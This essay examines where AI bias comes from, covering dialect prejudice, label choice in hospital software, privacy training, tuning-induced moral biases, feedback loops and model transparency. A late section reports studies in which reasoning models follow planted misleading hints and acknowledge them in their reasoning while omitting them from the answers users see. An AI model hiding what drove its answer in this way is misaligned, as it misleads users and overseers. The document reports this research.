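*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models continue a text in the dialect it began in. After a passage in African American English, all six assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation. Results on a multiple-choice version were mixed. Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose the matching dialect 63% of the time. A preference for standard English could reflect how much more of it there is in the training text, rather than contempt for anyone.

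### Whose language and whose judgement

Training data also contains more text in some languages than in others. OpenAI reported in 2020 that about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) studied Bengali, which has more than 260 million speakers but relatively few language tools. They cite a classification of the world's languages by the data and research devoted to them, in which 0.28% are "winners" and 88% are "left behind".

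Das and colleagues found 19 public datasets for teaching a program to judge whether a Bengali text is positive or negative. They tuned two pretrained models on each dataset, one multilingual and one built for Bengali, then gave the resulting 38 programs sentences that differed only in the identity they mentioned or implied. About 61% of the programs scored male identities significantly higher than female ones, and 24% did the reverse. Muslim identities scored higher than Hindu ones in 61% of the programs and lower in 24%.

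Das and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the backgrounds of the people who made the datasets and the biases of the programs, although *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (Kazi, Inani and colleagues, 2025) claims that any system people create or influence takes on its creators' biases. With only 19 datasets, and with most of their makers male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, the test could easily have missed a modest link. The choice of pretrained model made a clearer difference, as programs built on the Bengali model were generally less biased than those built on the multilingual one. This suggests that text from a language's own speakers helps, though none of the datasets produced programs free of bias.

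Raters are a much smaller group than the people who write text on the web. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, to write and compare answers. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that it had adjusted the model to the preferences of this group and of its own researchers, not to human values in general. The raters' culture is only part of the influence, because they worked from the company's instructions. Even with these instructions, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

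The tests reflect particular cultures too. Kazi and colleagues point out that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs were both crowdsourced in the United States, so their stereotypes are largely American. A model could score 50% on both and still be prejudiced against Bengali Hindus.

### What better data can cure

Premise 2 groups prejudice and past inequality together, but correcting the records helps only if the records are wrong. In the invented benefits office, the records showed 200 improper claims among the 5,000 from group A and 50 among the 5,000 from group B. Suppose 150 of those 200 were honest claims that officials refused because they distrusted group A. The office could re-examine its refusals, correct the labels and retrain the model, which would learn that the base rate is 1% in both groups.

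Now suppose the records are right, and group A has more improper claims because its members tend to work irregular hours and have to report their earnings every week. Re-examining the claims would confirm every label, and a retrained model would still wrongly flag more people in group A. The office could help them by simplifying its reporting rules, but not by correcting the data. The Toronto school boards' lists of surnames were also accurate, and Stinson observes that fixing that dataset would have meant making people change their names.

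Records can also be accurate but incomplete, and then better data does help. Stinson mentions Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps in the road to help a city decide where to make repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they sent in more reports. Even if every report was true, the city would still have needed more data from poorer areas. In LeCun's example, too, the photographs of white people were accurate but the data was incomplete.

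Someone who accepts the argument could reply that "better data" means data showing the world as it ought to be. Developers could, for example, rewrite their training text until "nurse" was as close to "he" as to "she". Caliskan and colleagues are sceptical of changing what a system represents. The association between nursing and women would be harmful in a program that assessed job applicants but useful in one that studied old job advertisements. People also disagree about which associations count as prejudices, and this changes over time. Caliskan and colleagues would prefer a system to keep the information and follow explicit rules about how to act on it, just as a person can know that an occupation is mostly female and still treat a male applicant fairly.

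Training improved GPT-3.5's statements about African Americans without improving its judgements of their dialect. Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct such judgements directly by training LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both the African American English and standard English versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' ratings narrowed for traits such as laziness and incoherence but widened for others, including intelligence and aggression. In side-by-side comparisons, the gap widened for eight of the twelve traits.

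## Sources of bias other than the training data

The argument that bias comes from human data depends on its fourth premise, that nothing else adds bias. If the premise is false, a developer could correct every record and still build a biased system. The retraining by Kondapally and colleagues made some dialect prejudice worse, which is one reason to doubt the premise.

In their 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias into three kinds according to its source. Most decision software at the time still followed rules that people wrote by hand. Preexisting bias comes from society and reaches the software through the institutions and attitudes of the people who commission or design it. Technical bias comes from technical limits or decisions, such as a faulty random number generator that keeps favouring people near the end of a database. Emergent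 bias appears only once people use the system, often because the users or their circumstances have changed. For example, software that screens claims might have been built when almost all claimants had steady monthly wages. If many claimants later took irregular work, it might start to treat their changing pay as a sign of dishonesty.

Training records that reflect prejudice are only one form of preexisting bias. Someone defending premise 4 would have to show that all other sources of bias are negligible or come from those records.

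### The choice of what to predict

American hospitals use software to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a typical one, which did not use race. They compared its scores with the insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically put forward anyone scoring in the top 3%.

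The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the tool to predict the next year's medical costs. Cost was a reasonable proxy for need because sick people usually cost more to treat and insurers record every payment. However, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poorer access to care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were. At the score at which the tool automatically put patients forward, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

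The tool came close to passing a calibration test on costs but failed on illness. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Hedden thinks calibration within groups is the only measure that fairness might require, but a tester has to choose an outcome to check it against, and a tester who chose costs would have cleared this tool.

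To isolate the effect of the choice of label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, with the same inputs and method, and changed only the label. One of the labels was "avoidable costs", meaning the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
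|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model that predicted illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. In a better-known result from the same article, removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. That result comes from a simulation that replaces healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin are equally ill. It uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model can predict perfectly, so the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

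The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This remedy corrected none of the cost records, which were already accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues do describe it as changing the data, "specifically, the labels we give it", which seems to support LeCun, and the lower spending on Black patients is a past inequality of the kind premise 2 describes. But a larger and more diverse set of cost records would only have taught the model the same pattern more precisely. The hospital needed someone to notice that it was using the model to predict the wrong thing.

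### How developers build the model

Two developers can train models on identical records and labels and still get different gaps between groups. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker argues that design choices such as the length of training and the use of privacy methods can cause or worsen bias. Another such choice is compression, in which developers remove some of a model's weights or store them less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware.

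Such choices can hurt a small group without much effect on overall accuracy. Suppose 5% of claimants belong to a minority, and a model that screens claims has a 10% error rate for both the minority and everyone else. If compressing the model doubles the minority's error rate to 20% and leaves the other rate unchanged, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%. A developer could easily accept that increase in return for a cheaper model. Stopping training early can have a similar effect, because models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones.

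Methods that protect people's privacy can also bias a model against small groups. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a model about whether a particular person's record was in the training data. At each training step, the usual method calculates how each example would change the model's weights, caps each example's influence, adds random noise to the total, and then adjusts the weights. The cap often weakens examples from small groups most, because the model still gets them wrong and they would otherwise have a large influence. The noise also hides a pattern more easily when few examples share it.

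In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that training with differential privacy reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A program trained this way to classify faces by gender was far less accurate for Black faces than for white ones. Groups with more complex data also lost more accuracy, so collecting equal numbers of examples might not close the gap.

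Private training itself may not cause all of the unfairness. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) mentions a recent suggestion that developers cause much of it by reusing settings they chose for ordinary training, and that settings chosen for private training could make the model as fair as a non-private one. If so, much of the harm comes from carelessly chosen settings rather than faults in the training data.

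A defender of premise 4 could correctly answer that most of these harms start with uneven data, since compression would do less damage to a group with plenty of examples. More data is sometimes the right remedy. But Hooker points out that real data is messy and that developers cannot foresee every feature on which a model might go wrong, so they cannot balance the data for all of them. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds that existing inequalities often make a perfectly balanced dataset impossible to obtain. When a harm requires both the uneven data and the design choice, changing either can reduce it, and the design is often easier to change.

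### Biases from tuning

Language models lean towards answering "no" however a moral question is worded, according to Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024) in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (published in *PNAS* in 2025). For example, a benefits claimant who learns that her flatmate, also a claimant, has an undeclared job might ask a chatbot "Should I report him?" or "Should I keep quiet?" If it answers "no" to the first question, it should answer "yes" to the second, but this bias may lead it to answer "no" to both.

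Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than the people. In the other 13, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, the models had a stronger omission bias, meaning a preference for doing nothing. The second study, with 474 people, reworded dilemmas so that choosing the same action required the opposite answer. Most of the models favoured "no" regardless of the wording. The people did not, and Cheung told 404 Media that this made the models' yes-no bias "quite surprising". The third study, with 491 people, found both the omission bias and the yes-no bias in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

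The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. The pretrained version and Centaur, a version that researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. This evidence comes from only one family of models, but it suggests that chatbot tuning caused the biases, rather than the web text or tuning in general.

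A model could learn to favour "no" from the human ratings used in tuning even if the raters have no such bias, so premise 4 is still in doubt although these ratings are human data too. A rater who sees one wording at a time may prefer a cautious "no" as the answer to each, without noticing that the two answers conflict. Maier concludes that collecting people's ratings of answers is not enough to detect such problems, and that developers should test systematically for inconsistent answers.

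The yes-no bias may have little to do with moral judgement. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes/no question ties together the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's position among the options, so reversing the question changes all three. A model that answers "no" both times may reject both courses of action, or it may just favour the word "no" or the second option. The difference matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, but the claimant gets contradictory advice either way.

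These results can be consistent with the findings of Yahia and colleagues and of Itzhak and colleagues, even though those studies traced stereotypes and many cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. Yahia and colleagues mainly tested associations between words, whereas Cheung and colleagues studied advice, which models learn to give in post-training. Itzhak and colleagues compared two tuning datasets with each other, so they would not have counted a habit that both datasets taught as an effect of tuning. A model can therefore learn to associate Italy with laziness in pretraining and develop a tendency to answer "no" in post-training.

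### Preference for machine-written text

Language models also favour text written by language models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which they would recommend. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. A small group of people faced the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine-written description.

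| | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

GPT-4 may write clearer abstracts than some scientists, so a preference for its text is not necessarily a bias. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's. The excess is 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product descriptions, but there is none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each type of item.

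Some models also tend to choose whichever option comes first. GPT-4 picked the first film summary 73% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, but this cancels out the effect only on average and can hide a strong preference. If a model takes the first option regardless of content 80% of the time, and chooses the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, it chooses the machine-written text only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%).

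The cause is uncertain. In *Reply to Yu et al.* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues agree with their critics that the human comparison should be repeated with larger and more varied groups of people. They suggest that the models may be showing a halo effect, in which a familiar style counts as evidence that the product is good. Ordinary prejudice could also contribute, since machine-written prose lacks the signs of nationality or class that people's writing can carry. That part of the bias would still come from human text.

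A language model's preference for its own writing could affect who gets a job interview. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They had each model they tested write a new opening summary for every résumé, leaving the work history, education and skills unchanged. The model then chose between the original and its own version. Six of the larger models chose their own version more than 96% of the time, while the smallest model tested did so 48% of the time.

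Some of that preference could reflect better writing, so the researchers adjusted for measures of style and quality. The bias of the larger models still exceeded 68%. Bias here is the probability that a model chooses its own version minus the probability that it chooses the other, so a bias of 68% means the model chooses its own version 84% of the time. People also judged 30 pairs for each of three models, which is a small sample. All three models chose their own version even where the judges thought the original was at least as good.

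In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. An employer can reduce this bias without changing any training data. Xu and colleagues cut it by more than 60% by instructing the model to ignore who wrote the résumé or by adding smaller models whose combined votes could override its choice.

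### Bias that develops in use

A system that starts out nearly unbiased can become biased through its own decisions. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and police records show 51 offences in the first and 49 in the second. Every day, a program sends the city's only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one offence wherever it goes. After 100 days, the records show 151 offences in the first district and still 49 in the second. Every record is true, and the program now seems to have been right about the first district from the start. Better initial data would not have prevented this. If the records had started equal, chance would have decided which district got the first patrol, and that district would have received every later patrol too.

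In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the method behind PredPol, a commercial predictive policing program, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded drug crime mostly in a few neighbourhoods. The program would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the predictions for the same areas rose further. The study was a simulation, so it does not show how police would have acted on the predictions.

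A benefits office would create a similar loop if it investigated only flagged claims and retrained its screening system on the results. It would keep finding improper claims among people it already suspected and rarely find any among others. DWP's random checks of low-risk requests help guard against this. A police force could likewise send some patrols to randomly chosen areas, or give less weight to offences found in places it visits often.

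A system can also change the judgement of the people who use it. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants, published in 2025 as *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, people briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether more of them looked sad or happy. The first group answered "sad" about 53% of the time, which was slightly too often. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer about 65% of the time. A new group, who began without this bias, answered "sad" about 56% of the time after working with the network. People who saw other people's answers instead did not develop a similar bias.

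The way developers define success in training can enlarge a bias. If 53% of people call an ambiguous picture sad and 47% call it happy, a program that must choose one answer, and scores a point whenever it matches a person's, does best by always answering "sad". People lean toward "sad" by only three percentage points from an even split, but the program gives that answer every time. According to premise 3, learning preserves the prejudice in the records, but here most of the final bias comes from the training objective and only a small part from the records.

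### The reply that design choices are human too

Defenders of the argument can reply that people made all these choices. Developers chose costs as the label, engineers decided to compress the model, and companies wrote the guidelines for raters. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* calls the effects of such choices "human-induced bias", as distinct from "data-induced bias". According to *Five views on the foundations of data science* (2026), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane holds that no choice in data science is neutral, and that even deciding not to look for bias reflects someone's values.

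The reply is correct, but it changes the argument. It replaces premise 4, that only human records add bias, with the claim that only human action does. People make machines, so the same is true of every fault in every machine, and of a bridge that collapsed because an engineer made an arithmetic mistake. The new premise still supports the conclusion that people are in some sense responsible, but it no longer supports the conclusion that better data is the cure.

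The two meanings of "human data" lead to different remedies. If it means the records, the hospital would check its cost records for errors and gaps and find them accurate, and the police would correct their crime figures, which the program would then distort again. If it means anything people did, the hospital can change the label and the police can change where they patrol. A company whose chatbot favours "no" can revise its tuning, and an employer can change the instructions it gives to a résumé screener.

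The broader version is also vague about fault. Probably no one at OpenAI, and none of the people who rated GPT-4o's answers, wanted it to prefer résumés it had written. They caused the bias only in the sense that it would not have existed without their work. A company that knows about the bias and keeps selling the model for hiring without testing it is at fault in a more ordinary sense, wherever the bias came from.

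The broader version also leaves open which of the many human choices to change. The most direct way to find out is to change one and keep the others fixed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with their labels. The benefits office could train its screen twice on the same claims, once to predict any improper payment and once to predict only large ones. If the second version wrongly flagged far fewer honest people in group A, the office could reduce the disparity without collecting or correcting any records. But it would have to decide whether catching small overpayments was worth wrongly flagging more of those people.

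## What transparency can and cannot justify

The benefits office can train its screen twice and compare the results because it has the model and the claim records. Claimants have neither, and an employer who rents a language model usually lacks its training data. People in this position often ask for transparency, by which they may mean any of three things:

- Disclosure about how a system was made covers its purpose, its training data, its tests and the choices its developers took. DWP's transparency record for its advances model is an example, though a thin one.
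- Explanation of a decision gives the reasons for one output, such as why the screen flagged this claim and not the next.
- Access lets outsiders examine the system themselves, by reading its code, running it on their own cases or studying its records. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's scores and health records to discover the bias in its software.

An organisation can provide one of these without the others. For example, the office could give every claimant a reason for the flag and still deny researchers access to the model.

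### Knowing the rule, the code and the run

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency means knowing the rule the program follows. For the claims screen, that would be which features it uses and how it weighs them. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule, such as what it does with a blank field. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. An example would be knowing that a clerk typed one claimant's income as £1,200 instead of £12,000.

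Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee another. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages. They knew what both packages were supposed to compute, but they did not find the coding errors, which other cosmologists had missed, until they compared the results. Neural networks usually present the opposite problem, because an engineer can follow one claim through the network number by number and still not know what rule the network has learned.

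Creel uses risk scores to show what only run transparency can reveal. A score based on earlier arrests can reproduce bias in policing, but detecting that bias requires knowing how the data were produced, because neither the formula nor the code will show it. Publishing the source code would therefore settle few disputes about bias.

### The argument that reliance requires understanding

Many people think that transparency is what justifies relying on a system at all. Their argument runs:

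1. People are justified in relying on an output only if they have good reason to believe it is correct.
2. They have such a reason only if they understand how the system produced it.
3. Nobody understands how a complex model, such as a large neural network, produces its outputs.
4. So nobody is justified in relying on such a model unless something makes it understandable.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case that supports it. Researchers noticed that their neural network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared on some images and described the machine that took them. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word could help the network predict illness where its developers tested it but cause errors in a hospital with different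 equipment, and the developers could not have seen this problem from the accuracy figure alone.

Computational reliabilists reject premise 2 because they accept a good record and other indicators in place of understanding. Durán and Pozzi also raise two objections to transparency as a source of justification. One is that it leads to a regress. Suppose the office buys a tool that explains the screen's flags. The tool is also a program, and it may miss an important factor, or its maker may have designed it to suit the office. To check it, the office would need another tool, which would also need checking. The chain ends only if it reaches something people can inspect directly, or if they accept some tool on faith.

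The regress doesn't start if the model itself is simple enough to read. People can also test an explaining tool without understanding it. If the tool attributes a flag to a recent house move, the office can delete the move from the record, run the screen again and see whether the flag disappears. But accepting this second reply means giving up premise 2, because the office would then be relying on the tool because of its test results, not because it understands how the tool works.

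The other objection is that seeing how a system reached an output does not show that the output is correct. A program may classify a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across, and a doctor may follow every step without learning whether the classification is right. Likewise, officials might know that the screen flags everyone who opened a bank account in the past month. They would still have to check some of the flagged claims to find out whether 2% or 25% are improper.

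Understanding could be necessary without being sufficient, so this does not refute premise 2. But it does mean that an office cannot offer an explanation in place of an error rate. Reasons are often more useful for rejecting an output than for supporting it. If the Toronto school boards had told parents that their children had no teacher because their surnames began with Z, anyone could have objected without statistics.

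### Readable models and tested ones

Rudin would avoid the regress by not using black boxes, which are models too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by a company. An interpretable model has a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. Rudin calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, though many developers assume it. Her claim applies particularly to structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as ages and numbers of arrests.

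COMPAS is Rudin's main example. A method called CORELS searched the Broward County data for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The resulting list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On these data its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

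A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. Readers can see what a short list leaves out, whereas many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Readers can also see that the list treats an 18-year-old man with no record more harshly than a woman of the same age, and object. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

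The philosopher Alex John London defends well-tested black boxes in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much of the breast as possible, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that testing matters more than explanation where people know little about causes. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because models that are less accurate miss more disease. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against that charge. London also argues that hospitals should use a model only for the exact task on which researchers have tested it, compare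 it with normal care in trials, and keep auditing it.

Both sides cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals but gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. It did so because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers therefore chose a less accurate model in which they could read the weight for asthma and correct it. London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. London also warns that people who can read the weights are tempted to treat associations as causes. But a trial of using the network to decide care might have exposed the danger only by putting patients at risk, whereas a doctor reading the weights could have spotted it beforehand.

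Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to. Rudin's rule permits a black box that is more accurate than any readable model, and London gives no reason to prefer a black box that is no more accurate. They mainly disagree about how often choosing a readable model reduces accuracy. Rudin had not met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, and recalls a project on New York's electricity grid in which the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. But Alcarva's neural network ranked borrowers noticeably better than logistic regression did, on the kind of data Rudin has in mind. An organisation can build both kinds of model and compare their accuracy in its own case. Rudin's weaker proposal would make this compulsory by requiring anyone who introduces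 a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were.

The comparison with aspirin fits a benefits office poorly. Patients can say whether their pain has gone, and trials compare them with patients who took something else. A benefits office mostly learns whether its staff agreed with the system's output, so it is harder to justify a black box there by its track record.

### Explaining one flagged claim

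Organisations that keep a black box often add a tool that produces feature attributions, numbers meant to show how much each fact contributed to a score. One well-known tool, LIME, fits a simple formula to the black box's behaviour around a single case. Suppose the screen gives a claimant a 45% risk and she asks why. She is self-employed and has just moved house, and these are the only two facts that affect her score. The tool then works as follows:

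1. It makes variants of her claim by changing the facts.
2. It runs the screen on each variant and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to variants that resemble her real claim. (To keep the arithmetic short, the weights here are equal.)
4. It finds the sum of contributions that comes closest to the recorded scores, by least squares.
5. It reports those contributions as the reasons for her score.

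| Variant | Screen's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed and moved | 45% | 35% |
| Moved only | 5% | 15% |
| Self-employed only | 5% | 15% |
| Neither | 5% | −5% |

The best formula starts at −5% and adds 20 percentage points for the move and 20 for self-employment. The claimant would probably conclude that her risk would have been 25% if she had not moved. In fact it would have been 5%, because the screen raises the risk only when both facts are present. SHAP, another popular tool, would also report 20 points for each fact, because it averages what each one adds over every order in which the facts could be added.

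Rudin argues that every such explanation must be wrong in some cases, since one that always matched the black box could replace it. Even a formula that closely matches the scores may rely on different facts from those the black box used. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American records, so a formula could predict a risk tool's scores fairly well from race. Someone using that formula might then tell a defendant that he scored high because he is Black, although the tool used only his age and record. Rudin makes this objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which fitted a formula that included race to the tool's scores. The objection does not affect ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates, which needed no such formula.

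Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, have a similar weakness. They don't show how the network used those parts. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog.

Attributions can still address a specific suspicion. Durán and Pozzi describe a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a model classified as low-income even though he had $14,000 in capital gains. A report on the model's inputs attributed this mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin. That may reassure him about one kind of discrimination, but it is not evidence that the model was right. Only 2.1% of people with capital gains above $10,000 were recorded as having low incomes.

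*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that such explanations are approximations, but argues that they can still help doctors understand what a system does and justify their decisions. A rough guide may be enough for a doctor who sees hundreds of cases, but the claimant has only one and would do better to ask the office to run it again without the house move. Her score would drop to 5%, so she would know exactly how the move had affected it. This is a counterfactual explanation, and its main weakness is that one case may have several. Removing her self-employment would have had the same effect.

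### The reasons a language model writes

A language model can write an explanation without any extra tool. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and officials who use one to review files may take this reasoning as an account of how it reached its recommendation. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used 498 test questions and 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The hints included flattery of the user's supposed view and clues in the question's metadata. Models gave the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the model's written reasoning mentioned the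 hint but the answer shown to the user did not. This share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 93.0% of responses and in its answer in none. The two papers seem to draw on the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence, and some of the wrong answers may have matched the hint by chance. Still, the gaps are large enough that a user who sees only the answer will often miss an influence that the reasoning would have revealed.

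A model's written reasoning can also omit factors that influenced its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for factors that change a model's decisions about job, loan and university applications but rarely appear in its reasoning. It cites 2025 work by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models mentioned artificial hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. This advantage disappeared for more realistic influences. On loan applications, a reasoning model and an ordinary model of the same size each had three biases that they rarely mentioned.

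Two models and one task are not much evidence, but the proposed explanation is plausible. A model can easily report an added hint because it is explicit, whereas a prejudice is embedded in what the model has learned. If that is right, written reasoning is least informative about the influences that applicants have most reason to worry about. An office that wanted to know whether a claimant's name affected a recommendation would have to change the name and run the model again.

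### What companies disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to many uses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the company's main model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. No later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although most of the companies have since released newer models.

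The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Some of this fall reflects a harder test and a different set of companies. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The four companies that joined the Index scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, while the other nine companies averaged about 49. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%.

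IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and four others averaged 36. These scores measure what a company publishes, so IBM's 95 is not evidence that its model makes fewer mistakes.

Training data was one of the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders cannot tell how much a good result reflects answers the model had already seen. Letting people download a model does not solve this. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all allow it but scored in the bottom half.

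This opacity limits how well outsiders can trace a commercial model's bias to its origin. Yahia and colleagues could link stereotypes to the pretraining text because they used open models. With a closed model, outsiders can measure a bias, but they cannot count how often it appears in the training text or compare the model before and after tuning.

Guessing why a model behaves as it does is risky, as research on hiring shows. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 29 models and 177 occupations, and finds that the models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. It traces these patterns to the models' training and internal representations. Anyone who assumed that the models copied employers' discrimination would have got the direction of the bias wrong for Black candidates. Without such evidence about a closed model,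 the claim that it learned a behaviour from the internet is only a hypothesis, and so is a company's assurance that it filtered the problem out.

Companies also differ in how much access they give outsiders. The Index covers, for example, whether a third party can examine the training data and a company's policy on suing researchers who test its models in good faith. Only some of the companies let outside evaluators test a model before release.

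### Transparency for the people who must judge

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that openness can end secrecy without reducing deception, because an institution can release more information than anyone can sort or assess. She has since argued that institutions should provide evidence that people can use to judge whether to trust them. Whether a disclosure passes this test depends on its readers. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif asks whether transparency is a property of AI systems or of the situation of people trying to understand them. On O'Neill's view, it must be at least partly the second. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) want AI companies to consider whom a report is for and what decisions it might inform.

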